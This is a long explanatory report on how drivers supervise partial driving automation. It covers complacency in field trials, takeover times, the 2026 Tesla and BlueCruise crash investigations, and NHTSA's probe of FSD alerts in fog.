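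Confidence can make a driver's ignorance of these systems worse. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) noted that earlier studies had found a group of drivers who knew little about the systems but were highly confident. When IIHS surveyed regular users in 2022, 53% of those with Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, as did 42% of those with Autopilot and 12% of those with ProPILOT Assist (IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*). CBS News put the sample at about 600 owners. Drivers can feel comfortable doing this without misunderstanding the system, and the three brands attract different buyers. Still, IIHS's president thought that design and marketing might be adding to the misconceptions. The systems have improved considerably since 2022, but all three still need a supervising driver.

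These surveys measure knowledge and attitudes. They do not show how many crashes the gaps cause.

### Two crashes in 2026

Crashes are easy to misread as evidence about automation. In a 2016 paper, Casner, Hutchins and Norman wrote that an Airbus A320 crew had fought the automation for control in 1988 until it flew the plane into trees. John Lauber, a former member of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), pointed out that the captain had deliberately flown too low and slow at an air show. Norman published a correction and apologised. Two Tesla crashes in the summer of 2026 need to be interpreted with similar care.

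The first crash in the news was in Katy, Texas, on June 19. A Model 3 drove down a residential street with a 30 mph limit, went straight on where the street ended at a junction, and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that self-driving was on, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). Investigators recovered the car's data, and NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), states that he had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%.

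Both accounts could be true, because pressing the accelerator with ordinary ACC overrides the system's choice of speed without switching the system off. The system can therefore be on while the driver's foot sets the speed. A driver who thinks only in terms of "on" and "off" has no category for this state, and might expect the car to brake for a junction while he is pressing the accelerator.

Nothing published yet shows that this driver made that mistake. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he told police he had passed out, and that his phone held searches such as "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". He might have lost consciousness with his foot on the pedal, mistaken the accelerator for the brake, or sped up on purpose. The pedal data fit all three explanations, but only the last leaves much room for confusion about what FSD would still do. The data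 count against the simplest explanation, that FSD set the speed of 70 mph. The Next Web also wrote that the NTSB had found the driver caused the crash, but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, crashed a 2023 Model S on July 14 in Palo Alto, California. According to DeMattia in *It's Always Your Fault*, he was travelling at 20 mph when his phone slid off his lap. He looked away to retrieve it, and the car veered into oncoming traffic and hit a Mercedes. Shanahan broke his nose, three ribs and a hand, and the other driver was unhurt. At 20 mph, a car covers about 27 metres in three seconds.

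News outlets disagree about whether Autopilot was on. Carscoops wrote that Shanahan had wrongly assumed it was engaged, which would be a clear case of mode confusion. DeMattia wrote that it was on. Shanahan's own account supports neither version. In NBC Sports' *Kyle Shanahan says his Tesla was on autopilot before accident* (2026), he said he did not know whether the system had malfunctioned or he had "knocked it off" when he turned around.

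The second possibility is plausible, because Autopilot stops centering the car when the driver steers, and a person reaching behind the seat can easily pull on the wheel. If he turned it off this way without noticing, he was confused about the mode in the last few seconds before the crash. If Autopilot was on and failed, he knew the mode but should not have relied on it. Either way, he was not watching the road. He had used Autopilot for nine years and said he had "zero worries" at 20 mph, so the crash is much better evidence of misplaced trust than of mode confusion.

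### Who takes the blame

The driver has the legal duty to supervise a Level 2 system, but a court can still consider whether the company was also at fault. Shanahan blamed himself. "It is always your fault," he said, "whether you're on autopilot or not." Police did not cite him, which a spokesperson attributed to an officer's discretion (ESPN's *Police*, 2026). In Texas, prosecutors charged a driver with manslaughter, and the dead woman's family is suing both him and Tesla for negligence (ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman*, 2026). Carscoops' statement that liability in a Level 2 crash rests solely on the driver is therefore too strong.

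The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the tendency to blame an automated system's failure on the nearest human, even one who had little control over it. The human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Walter Huang's fatal crash in 2018 shows why the idea appeals to critics of Level 2. Tesla blamed his inattention. According to Electrek, he had six seconds before his car hit the barrier and never touched the wheel. An attentive driver could have steered away in six seconds, but that is less than the ten seconds in Norman's estimate. Canellas and Haga think the law should take account of this. They argue that a designer can be liable for omitting a precaution if scientists already knew, at the time of the accident, that its omission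 was linked to such accidents. They consider decades of research on monitoring enough to meet that test.

The car records what the driver did with the pedals and the wheel, and the manufacturer often sees those records first. Tesla's head of AI software announced that the Katy driver had floored the accelerator, and the NTSB reported the same thing weeks later. The Atlantic's *My Self-Driving Car Crash* (2026), an account by a driver who crashed while using Tesla's system, criticises the company's data logging for often placing legal responsibility on drivers. The log was useful evidence in Katy, but a log of pedal presses shows the driver's errors better than it shows a confusing display or years of smooth driving that led the driver to relax.

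If the Katy driver sped up deliberately, he had plenty of control, so the crash is a poor example of a moral crumple zone. Shanahan's case is mixed because he chose to look away, but only after nine years in which the system had given him little reason to keep watching.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to test whether drivers feel responsible, in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. "Meaningful human control" is the principle that an automated system should respond to the reasons of the people it serves, and that at least one person should be answerable for what it does. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road at a fixed 50 km/h. In every automated run, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent a collision.

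Each participant did four runs with shared control and four with traded control. In shared control, driver and machine both acted on the steering wheel all the time. In traded control, the machine steered until the driver pushed hard enough to take over. With shared control, drivers reacted faster to the failures and kept a larger safety margin. The researchers detected reactions slightly differently in the two modes, so the difference in reaction speed is less certain than it looks. Ratings of responsibility were fairly high in both modes and did not differ significantly.

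George and colleagues found this troubling. Telling people beforehand that they had to supervise seems to have been enough to make them feel responsible, even when the system made supervising harder. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly tended to report more control, so a driver's sense of control is weak evidence of actual control.

The experiment was better suited to testing a method than to describing drivers in general. Participants knew that the automation might fail, they had no pedals, and each run lasted under two minutes, which left no time to become complacent. In written answers afterwards, some participants said they felt less responsible on monotonous stretches or when their hands were off the wheel, and both conditions are common for owners of real systems.

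### Drivers who need the most help

The strongest case against this worry comes from people who find driving hard. Carolyn McBride, a 72-year-old quoted by Carscoops, has trouble seeing at night and said her Tesla had kept her from hitting a pedestrian. Tesla has promoted a testimonial from a man with cerebral palsy who said FSD let him go wherever he wanted, and called the system "a guardian angel for you, and others on the road". Someone tired after a long shift might say much the same. For these drivers, steering and speed control take effort, and a system that does both leaves them more attention for watching the road.

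A supervising driver is also the fallback when the system fails. A driver who cannot see a pedestrian in the dark cannot correct a system that has missed one, and a tired driver will struggle more than most to keep watching when there is nothing to do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system misses 1 hazard in 1,000 and an alert driver misses 1 in 100. If their misses are unrelated, they will both miss only 1 hazard in 100,000. A driver with poor night vision might miss 1 in 4, so that driver and the system would both miss 1 in 4,000. That is 25 times as many as with the alert driver, but far fewer than the driver with poor night vision would miss alone.

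A driver and an automated system often miss hazards in the same conditions, because darkness and fog affect cameras as well as eyes. The Associated Press reported that American regulators are investigating crashes in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. Automatic emergency braking could also provide some of the protection that partial automation does, while leaving the driver to steer.

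Whether the system makes these people's driving safer depends largely on what they would do without it. A driver who has to make the trip anyway may well be safer with it. Someone who would otherwise have stayed at home or let a better driver drive adds a risk. The testimonials cannot show which case is more common, because they come from people whose trips went well.

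## Do drivers keep watching the road when the car steers itself?

Most new users of partial automation start out careful, and many relax over the following weeks. Researchers disagree about how much of that change is due to the automation. In the best-known American trial, drivers did other things and took their hands off the wheel more often as they got used to the system. Another project, which also had its drivers go without automation on some days, found much less difference.

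### Two ways attention slips

Psychologists distinguish two routes to inattention. The first is the vigilance decrement, in which people detect less the longer they keep watch. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on monitoring came from research on this effect. The decrement develops within a single drive and can affect someone who doesn't trust the system at all. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton concluded from a 2018 simulator study that drivers of automated vehicles miss more hazards as time passes.

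Automation complacency, which Bainbridge also described, develops over many drives and can affect a driver who is wide awake. Rest can restore vigilance, but complacency carries over to the next trip and may last until the system makes an alarming mistake.

Researchers measure the vigilance decrement by presenting rare hazards and comparing how many of them drivers miss early and late in a drive. They measure complacency by following the same drivers for weeks, which is what field studies mostly do. In IIHS's trials with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), an average trip included only 13 minutes of highway driving, so a vigilance decrement hardly had time to appear.

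### What researchers can record

Researchers can't measure a driver's attention directly, so they record behaviour that usually goes with it, such as where the driver looks, which they track with cameras. Drivers tend to look away when they see no threat, and the longer they look away, the more likely it is that a threat will appear without their noticing. But a driver can stare at the road while thinking about something else.

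Hand position is easier to record than gaze but tells researchers less about attention, because a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone, or let go of it while watching the traffic closely. Secondary tasks, meaning anything other than driving, also differ in whether they occupy the eyes or hands. Texting takes the eyes and a hand, so researchers class it as "visual-manual", while listening to the radio takes neither.

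Researchers can also measure attention during a drive with a detection response task, in which the driver presses a button in response to a small light or vibration. Slow responses suggest that something else is occupying the driver's mind, which could be either careful supervision of the car or confusion about what it is doing.

### The IIHS and MIT trial

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), ten volunteers each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control (ACC) and Pilot Assist, which adds lane centering and is designed for use with hands on the wheel. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they were handling electronics or had both hands off the wheel.

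IIHS publicised the results in 2020, then found errors in how analysts had labelled the Volvo footage. They relabelled all of it, and the effects grew. According to the correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), the ten drivers' chance of being disengaged more than tripled over a month with Pilot Assist, and their chance of driving with no hands on the wheel rose 17-fold.

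IIHS seems to have mixed up two comparisons in that notice. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same ten drivers again and added two new groups. For the original ten, the figure of 17 compares Pilot Assist with manual driving in the last two weeks. Compared with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, the increase was about 9.5 times. Both figures are ratios of odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), which are close to ratios of chances when events are rare.

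The shares of driving time are less dramatic. With Pilot Assist on, the original ten drivers had both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of the time in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the last two. Together they used the system for only about an hour in those last two weeks, so 6.2% is roughly four minutes.

The table shows the share of highway time that drivers in each group spent on visual-manual activities, including eating, grooming, and using phones and touchscreens.

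| Group | Weeks | Manual | ACC alone | Pilot Assist | Total hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (original ten) | 1–2 | 12.1% | 7.6% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| A | 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (ten drivers) | 1–2 | 12.8% | 14.7% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| B | 3–4 | 9.6% | 16.3% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (nine drivers) | 1–2 | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C | 3–4 | 18.7% | 17.9% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

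Much of the threefold increase in group A comes from how careful people were at the start. In the first two weeks, they did other things about half as often with Pilot Assist as when driving manually. By the end, they did them slightly more often with Pilot Assist, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. They also became more distracted when driving manually, which suggests that some of the change came from getting used to the car and its cameras.

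Group B showed a similar rise, but in different activities. These drivers almost never let go of the wheel, and over time they used electronics less and ate and groomed themselves more. Their 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes across ten people, so one or two long meals could account for much of it.

Group C drivers were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist from the beginning, roughly twice as much as when they drove manually. They also used the system far more than the other groups, so they provide the most data. It is hard to say why they skipped the careful stage, because Volvo had updated the software so that lane centering dropped out less often, and the researchers had changed how they recruited and trained people. Groups A and B heard mainly about the system's limits, while group C heard mainly about its benefits.

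### Speed control alone

ACC alone had weaker and less consistent effects. Group A did other things less often with ACC than when driving manually, throughout the trial. Group B had about twice the odds of doing other things with ACC in the last two weeks. Some earlier studies also linked ACC to doing other things more often, and others linked it to longer following gaps and gentler braking.

One likely reason for the difference is that drivers using ACC still have to steer, so they soon have to look back at the road. With lane centering, they no longer need to look up to steer. This fits Young and Stanton's simulator results from 1997, in which automatic steering freed far more of the driver's attention than ACC did.

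The US Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (2022) found that automated speed control could even lead drivers to look at the road more. In the study, 48 people drove an 18.5-mile simulated loop four times over about two weeks. A quarter of them had no assistance, and the others had cooperative adaptive cruise control (ACC), a lane-keeping system, or both. The groups looked at the road about equally in the first session. Later, those with cooperative ACC looked at the road more and at the inside of the car less, probably because they no longer had to check their speed.

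The lane-keeping system in this experiment was a lane departure prevention system. It vibrated the seat near the edge of the lane and steered only once the car had crossed the line. Even the drivers with both systems were steering, so the experiment provides little evidence about cars that steer continuously.

FHWA also wanted to know why drivers with automation respond badly to emergencies in so many simulator studies. Drivers should get worse with experience if the problem is that they come to rely on the system, and better if the problem is that they don't yet understand it. To find out, the researchers sent a deer or a barrel across the road in the first and last sessions.

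More than 80% of drivers hit the obstacle. In the group with both systems, all 12 drivers hit it in the first session and 8 did in the last. Among drivers with no assistance, the number fell from 11 to 9. None of the changes was statistically significant. When nearly everyone crashes, collisions are a poor measure of who was paying attention. Participants' opinion of the systems also stayed neutral, so the experiment may not have produced the trust that leads to complacency.

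### Comparing like with like

Drivers choose when to switch automation on, which makes most field results hard to interpret. If they prefer both to use automation and to text on quiet roads, they will text more often when it is on, even if automation and texting don't affect each other.

Suppose that half a commute is quiet and half is busy, and that a driver texts for 10% of the quiet time and 2% of the busy time, whatever the car is doing. The driver uses automation for 90% of the quiet half and 30% of the busy half. Texting then takes up:

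- with automation on: (0.45 × 10% + 0.15 × 2%) ÷ 0.60 = 8% of the time
- driving manually on the same trips: (0.05 × 10% + 0.35 × 2%) ÷ 0.40 = 3%
- on a day with no automation at all: 6%

In this example, automation appears to more than double texting even though it has no effect. The same problem could affect the IIHS and MIT trial, because its drivers also chose when to use Pilot Assist. The researchers looked only at highway driving above 25 mph, which reduces the differences between roads but does not remove them. However, choice of road does not easily explain why groups A and B changed over the month, unless they also changed where they used the system.

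University of Utah researchers addressed the problem in a project funded by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023). Thirty people who had never used partial automation commuted for six to eight weeks in a Tesla, Volvo, Nissan or Cadillac. On one randomly chosen day each week, they had to drive without automation. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, compared those days with days of similar weather on which drivers could use it. Analysts coded the drivers' behaviour from 297 hours of video, with painter's tape over part of the screen so that they could not see whether automation was on.

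Drivers showed more visible tiredness, texted more and did more secondary tasks overall when using automation than when they had chosen to drive manually. Compared with the days without automation, only radio listening was significantly higher. Drivers used automation less in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks. Cooper and colleagues concluded that people tend to switch it on when they are already at risk of tiredness. Similarly, they say nobody knows whether people filmed asleep in self-steering cars would have fallen asleep while driving manually and run off the road.

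This is the best evidence against the idea that partial automation makes drivers inattentive. If anything, the comparison was slightly biased against automation, because it compared the stretches where drivers chose to use automation with whole commutes without it. In the invented example, that would be 8% with automation and 6% without. But thirty drivers are too few to rule out a modest increase in texting. Phone use also rose from week to week with or without automation, possibly because drivers were getting comfortable with a borrowed car.

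But the cars warned drivers more often as the weeks passed. In all but the Cadillac, which only one person drove, a warning meant that the driver had not put enough force on the steering wheel. Some drivers received nearly two warnings a minute and silenced them by nudging the wheel. The researchers interpreted the increase as drivers learning the system's limits. It could equally be complacency, and a day without automation can't show which explanation is right because the warnings come only when the automation is on.

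### More effort, at least at first

The same thirty people also took tests on the highway before and after their weeks of commuting. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, found that performance on the detection response task indicated a higher workload with partial automation than without it. They suggested that drivers may pay more attention to the road when supervising the automation than when driving themselves. After six to eight weeks, workload with automation had fallen, but only on the easier stretch of highway. Recordings of brain activity did not show the same pattern.

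Young and Stanton's simulator results suggested the opposite. Drivers may watch an unfamiliar system more closely at 70 mph on a real road, where they could be hurt, than in a simulator. FHWA suggests something similar, citing a 2020 study in which people driving a research car on a real road were more alert with automation and their minds wandered somewhat less.

Drivers can therefore have a higher workload on a first outing and still pay less attention later. Strayer and colleagues also surveyed their drivers, who reported that with experience they became more comfortable using the automation without monitoring it closely and did more unrelated things while it was on. The Utah and IIHS researchers both saw people relax within weeks, especially where driving was easy, but they differ on whether people relax more than they would in an ordinary car.

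Simulator studies cited by Cooper and colleagues suggest that a secondary task can keep a bored driver from getting sleepy. But complex tasks slow the return to manual control, so listening to a radio programme is a much safer way to relieve boredom than texting.

### Learning the timing of the reminders

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied how drivers respond to a car's reminders to pay attention. Fourteen drivers who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Autopilot inferred attention from force on the steering wheel. If it detected no force, it showed a message and a flashing blue light, then added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of automatic steering for the rest of the trip.

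The drivers received 3,858 reminders on 1,233 trips. They learned to respond faster, so fewer reminders escalated in the second half of the month. But they also triggered more first-stage reminders, looked away from the road more and spent more time on other activities. They had learned how long they could look away before the car reacted, and used that time. Prolonged inattention still led to 16 lockouts, though these became less frequent.

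Mueller and colleagues concluded that if people learn a system's rules this well, better rules could lead to better habits. The result also makes reminders harder to use as a measure of attention, because a driver who responds promptly to each one may be alert or may have learned to nudge the wheel without looking up from a phone.

### Borrowed cars and small groups

Each group in the IIHS and MIT trial had only about ten drivers, so one unusual driver could change the result. One participant in group C, who liked to steer with a leg at more than 55 mph, accounted for 87% of the group's hands-free driving with ACC in the last two weeks. The small groups also make the estimates imprecise. In group A, the odds of handling a phone while using Pilot Assist rose an estimated 6.6-fold over the month, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 1,065, so the data are compatible with almost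 any change, including a large fall.

Larger samples solve only part of the problem. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, recruited 120 drivers for its *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, but they too drove borrowed cars for four weeks. People who know they are being filmed in someone else's car may behave better than usual, but they may also fiddle more with an unfamiliar touchscreen. The volunteers were not typical drivers either. Everyone in the three Volvo groups had attended college, and the Utah project excluded anyone who had caused an accident in the previous two years.

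These trials probably understate complacency because the drivers were new to the systems. A month is too short to learn how rarely a good system fails, and owners have years. Reagan and colleagues note that a study of Tesla drivers found a much higher share of hands-free driving than theirs did. In interviews, some Tesla owners admitted to defeating the sensors that check for hands on the wheel. The cars in these trials date from 2017 to 2020. Newer systems fail less often, which gives drivers less reason to watch, but more of them use cameras to check where drivers are looking.

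### The BlueCruise crashes

In each of two fatal crashes in early 2024, an inattentive driver using Ford's hands-free BlueCruise in a 2022 Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary car at night at over 70 mph. Neither the driver nor the Mach-E braked or steered beforehand. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) attributes both crashes to drivers who relied too much on the automation.

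In San Antonio, Texas, on February 24, a Ford Mach-E hit a Honda that had stopped in the center lane of a highway, killing the Honda's driver. Moments earlier, a Chevrolet ahead of the Mach-E had changed lanes to avoid the Honda. The NTSB concluded that the Mach-E's driver was probably looking at the navigation system. Alcohol had impaired the Honda's driver, which may be why the car had stopped there.

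BlueCruise tracks the driver's eyes with a camera, but it gave a warning only after five continuous seconds of looking away. A brief glance at the road reset the timer. At 74.7 mph, the Mach-E travelled about 167 metres in five seconds. If a half-second glance reset the timer, a driver could look away for four and a half seconds out of every five without a warning. The San Antonio driver had looked away repeatedly, looking at the road only very briefly in between.

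The second crash happened on March 3 in Philadelphia, where the Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. It hit two stopped cars and killed their drivers. The Ford driver had been drinking, may have used cannabis, and was probably using a phone. The camera could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, so she could have used the phone without setting off a warning.

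These cases show that a driver can neglect the road for some time without the monitoring system detecting it. They don't show how often people look away while using BlueCruise, or whether they do it more than in other cars. Investigators of fatal crashes are bound to find a lot of inattention, because attentive drivers avoid many crashes. The Philadelphia driver might well have crashed without BlueCruise.

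They also show how much depended on the driver. Ford had designed the adaptive cruise control not to slow the car at speeds above 65 mph for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving, because false alarms could make it brake for signs and bridges. This was not in the owner's manual. Automatic emergency braking could still have acted, but Ford told investigators that it did not expect current systems to do so in conditions like these.

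Ford pointed out that one of the two drivers was drunk, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. It also told CNN, in a story on KTVZ's website, that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That statement is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which was about how Ford designed the system to work.

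## How well do drivers take back control?

Drivers usually take back control within a few seconds when the car warns them early enough. Most of the evidence for this comes from simulated Level 3 systems, which let drivers do something else until an alarm signals them to take over. A driver supervising a Level 2 car may get no alarm, and then has to notice the failure before responding. Researchers know less about how well drivers do this, and the results so far are less encouraging.

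### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a car with partial automation is approaching a lorry that has stopped in its lane, and the driver is reading the navigation screen. The driver has to notice that something needs attention, look at the road, understand that the lorry is stationary, decide whether to brake or change lanes, act, and then stabilize the car by bringing its speed and position back under steady control. In practice these steps overlap, and a startled driver may brake before working out why.

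For *Automation Aftereffects* (2022), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues filmed drivers taking back control on a test track near Gothenburg. Seventeen Volvo employees sat at the wheel of a car with a Level 3 traffic jam system, which a person in the back seat simulated by driving with a second steering wheel. The participants played a game on a tablet until a tone, a tug of the seat belt and a dashboard message signalled them to take over, which they did by holding down two buttons on the wheel.

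Most drivers had their hands on the wheel and their eyes off the game within two seconds of the warning. But they usually looked at the dashboard before the road, possibly because they had to find the buttons. On average, they switched the automation off 2.9 seconds after the warning when it had been on for 4.5 minutes, and 3.5 seconds after when it had been on for 14 minutes.

Most of that difference probably came from how drivers used the buttons rather than from drowsiness or boredom. After the longer drive, four people had to try twice because they clicked the buttons instead of holding them down for 0.6 seconds. Without those four, the average was 3.1 seconds. Pipkorn and her co-authors suggest that requiring only a click, or letting drivers take over by braking or steering, could have prevented the problem.

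### What a few seconds cost

At 110 km/h, a car covers about 31 metres every second, so a three-second takeover uses up about 92 metres before the driver has changed anything. If the driver then brakes to a halt, the total distance is:

stopping distance = speed × takeover time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

With hard braking at 8 m/s², that comes to 92 + 58 = 150 metres. If the lorry is 150 metres away when the warning sounds, a driver who takes three seconds stops just short of it. A driver who takes four seconds covers more than half of the braking distance in that extra second and hits the lorry at about 80 km/h.

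Average takeover times are therefore a poor guide to safety, because a system that allows just enough time for the average driver leaves many others with too little. After 14 minutes of automation on the Gothenburg track, takeover times had a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds. A driver two standard deviations slower than average would have needed 5.9 seconds and, at 110 km/h, would have travelled 72 metres further than the average driver before taking over.

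### What the pooled studies found

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of takeovers, and Pipkorn and colleagues report their results. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Takeover time depended on whether drivers had practised and whether they were doing something else, especially with an object in their hands.

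An average below three seconds is compatible with Norman's estimate that drivers need ten seconds or more, because the two figures measure different things. Takeover studies usually measure the time from the warning until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Norman was estimating how long it takes to notice and understand an anomaly, and a driver can grab the wheel in two seconds without yet knowing what is wrong.

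Gold and colleagues examined the speed and quality of more than 700 takeovers in simulated Level 3 driving. Time budget, traffic density and repetition mattered most. The time budget is how long the car would take to reach the hazard after the warning. Drivers tend to use some of any extra time they get. Pipkorn and colleagues calculate from Zhang's results that drivers with a ten-second budget would take about 3.2 seconds on average to take over. A slow takeover can therefore be a good one if the driver spent the time checking the mirrors.

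Traffic density probably matters because it makes the decision harder. On an empty motorway, a driver can steer around a stopped car almost without thinking. With cars alongside, the driver has to find a gap or brake, and consider whoever is behind.

Simulator results may overstate how well drivers take back control on the road, because people get better at takeovers with practice and volunteers often do several in an hour, knowing that another is likely. Someone who owns a reliable system may not have dealt with an urgent takeover for months, if ever, and probably performs more like a volunteer on the first attempt than like the average of all attempts.

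Simulators can also make drivers look worse than they are. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 comparison by Eriksson, Banks and Stanton in which drivers took 1.4 seconds longer to take over in a simulator than on a real road. In another study they cite, drivers on German motorways all took over safely and steadied the car within five seconds. But the reassuring results from real traffic come from the easiest kind of takeover, in which drivers have no hazard to deal with, because researchers can't ethically create one on a public road.

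### When the car gives no warning

The physical part of these results also applies to Level 2, since hands and feet take just as long to reach the controls. A supervising driver watching the road should do better than a Level 3 driver playing a game, because the supervisor already knows most of what is on the road. But supervising drivers often look away, and then they are in the same position as a Level 3 driver who gets no warning to take over.

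In a silent failure, the automation stops doing part of its job without alerting the driver. The published takeover times leave out the most uncertain part of the response, which is the time the driver takes to notice the failure. A driver holding the wheel might notice within a fraction of a second as the car begins to drift, but one looking at a phone might not notice at all.

Lane centering that drops out just before a bend shows how little time there can be. If the car goes straight on while the road curves away, the distance it drifts from its proper path is roughly:

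sideways drift = (speed × time)² ÷ (2 × radius of the bend)

If the automation stops steering at 110 km/h on a gentle motorway bend with a radius of 750 metres, a car with 0.9 metres to spare on each side reaches the lane line in 1.2 seconds. After 2.72 seconds, the average time drivers take to resume control after a warning, it is 4.6 metres off course, more than the width of a lane. Only a driver who is already watching, with hands on or very near the wheel, has a realistic chance of keeping the car in its lane.

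When adaptive cruise control (ACC) fails, the driver often has more time to react, but may spend it waiting for the car to brake. In a simulator experiment by Stanton, Young and McCaulder, a third of the participants ran into a braking car that ACC had missed. *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?* (Louw, Goncalves and colleagues, 2021) cites several later studies in which drivers using ACC reacted more slowly to critical situations than drivers without it.

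These experiments are closer to Level 2 driving than experiments with warned takeovers, but they can't show how often silent failures end badly on the road. Researchers choose failures that need a response, usually difficult ones. Owners correct many small failures by nudging the wheel or touching the brake, and nobody records most of these as takeovers.

### Tesla's alerts in fog and glare

In October 2024, the American regulator NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four reported crashes on public roads in poor visibility. It is examining whether the system failed to warn drivers. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies only on cameras, so Tesla added software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the images and to alert the driver.

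NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which summarises the first phase of the investigation, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In Tesla's responses, NHTSA also found further crashes in which the driver got no alert or got one too late. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

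Tesla began working on an update on June 28, 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

Drivers can see fog and glare, but they can't see how badly these affect the cameras, and low sun may spoil a camera's image without dazzling the driver. Fog also leaves less time to react. If a driver can see only 100 metres ahead, a car at 110 km/h covers that distance in 3.3 seconds. Even a three-second takeover followed by hard braking needs 150 metres, so a driver who waits for an obstacle to appear has waited too long. The right time to take over and slow down is when the fog begins, and a timely alert could prompt the driver to do so.

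In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a long list of questions. According to the letter, the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. NHTSA asked how long the software takes to recognise poor visibility, how soon it then alerts the driver, and how long after the alert it switches off. The answers would show how much time a driver has to take over.

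In 2024, Tesla changed the alert for degraded FSD from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver looking at a phone can hear a chime but may not see a yellow message. Tesla may have had a good reason, since people learn to ignore an alarm that often sounds when nothing is wrong. NHTSA asked what testing supported the decision.

The letter also asks whether some of Tesla's public statements were accurate. When someone posted that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Elon Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed that would have little reason to take over in fog.

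NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and will also examine six more recent incidents. The Associated Press reported that the upgrade raises the possibility of a recall. Tesla had until August 12 to answer the July letter. In early December, the investigation still appeared to be open, with no recall announced.

Nine crashes are too few to show whether FSD is more dangerous in fog than a person driving manually. The true number may be higher, because Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data kept it from identifying relevant crashes consistently. But the evidence suggests that at least some drivers had to detect the system's failure themselves or learned of it too late to respond.

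### The minutes afterwards

Even after a smooth takeover, people may drive a little differently for a while. Researchers call these changes aftereffects and have looked for them in experiments, mainly in steering, speed and the distance drivers keep from the car ahead.

In a German simulator experiment published in 2014, 19 people drove manually, then spent about 20 minutes in an automated convoy, and then drove manually again. The convoy kept them 0.3 seconds behind the car in front, or about 8 metres at 100 km/h. Their average gap when driving manually fell from 2.7 seconds before the convoy (75 metres at 100 km/h) to 2.1 seconds afterwards (58 metres), and a few people then followed at only half a second. The gap returned to about its earlier level after roughly 10 km, or six minutes.

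Another 22 people drove the whole route manually. Their gaps did not shrink, so tiredness or boredom is unlikely to explain the convoy drivers' shorter gaps. The convoy drivers also weaved more in their lane after the automated stretch, but the manual drivers did too, so the extra weaving probably came from the long simulator session rather than the automation. The comparison is weaker because the researchers added the manual group later and tested it at another university.

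The convoy drivers may have got used to having a car close ahead, so a normal gap looked large. They may also have learned that nothing bad happened at 8 metres. Louw's team at the University of Leeds tested whether drivers had to watch the automation for it to influence them. They recruited 32 people for a simulated drive in town at up to 40 mph and analysed results from 28. One group could look around freely while the car drove, as at Level 2. The other searched for arrows on a touchscreen, as a Level 3 driver might. For both groups, the automation kept a gap of 1.5 seconds to the car ahead on some stretches and 0.5 seconds on others.

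On average, participants kept a gap of 3.78 seconds before they used the automation and 2.7 seconds afterwards. The two groups did not differ, so people apparently did not need to watch the road continuously to adopt the shorter gap. But they could have glimpsed the car ahead during the task, and all of them saw it briefly when they took over.

The fall of about one second in the gap probably overstates the effect. Everyone did the manual drive first and nobody drove manually throughout, so some of the change could come from getting used to the simulator. Louw and his colleagues acknowledge that the first gaps were longer than the 1.2 to 2.5 seconds typical on real roads. Even the shortened gap of 2.7 seconds was cautious by that standard.

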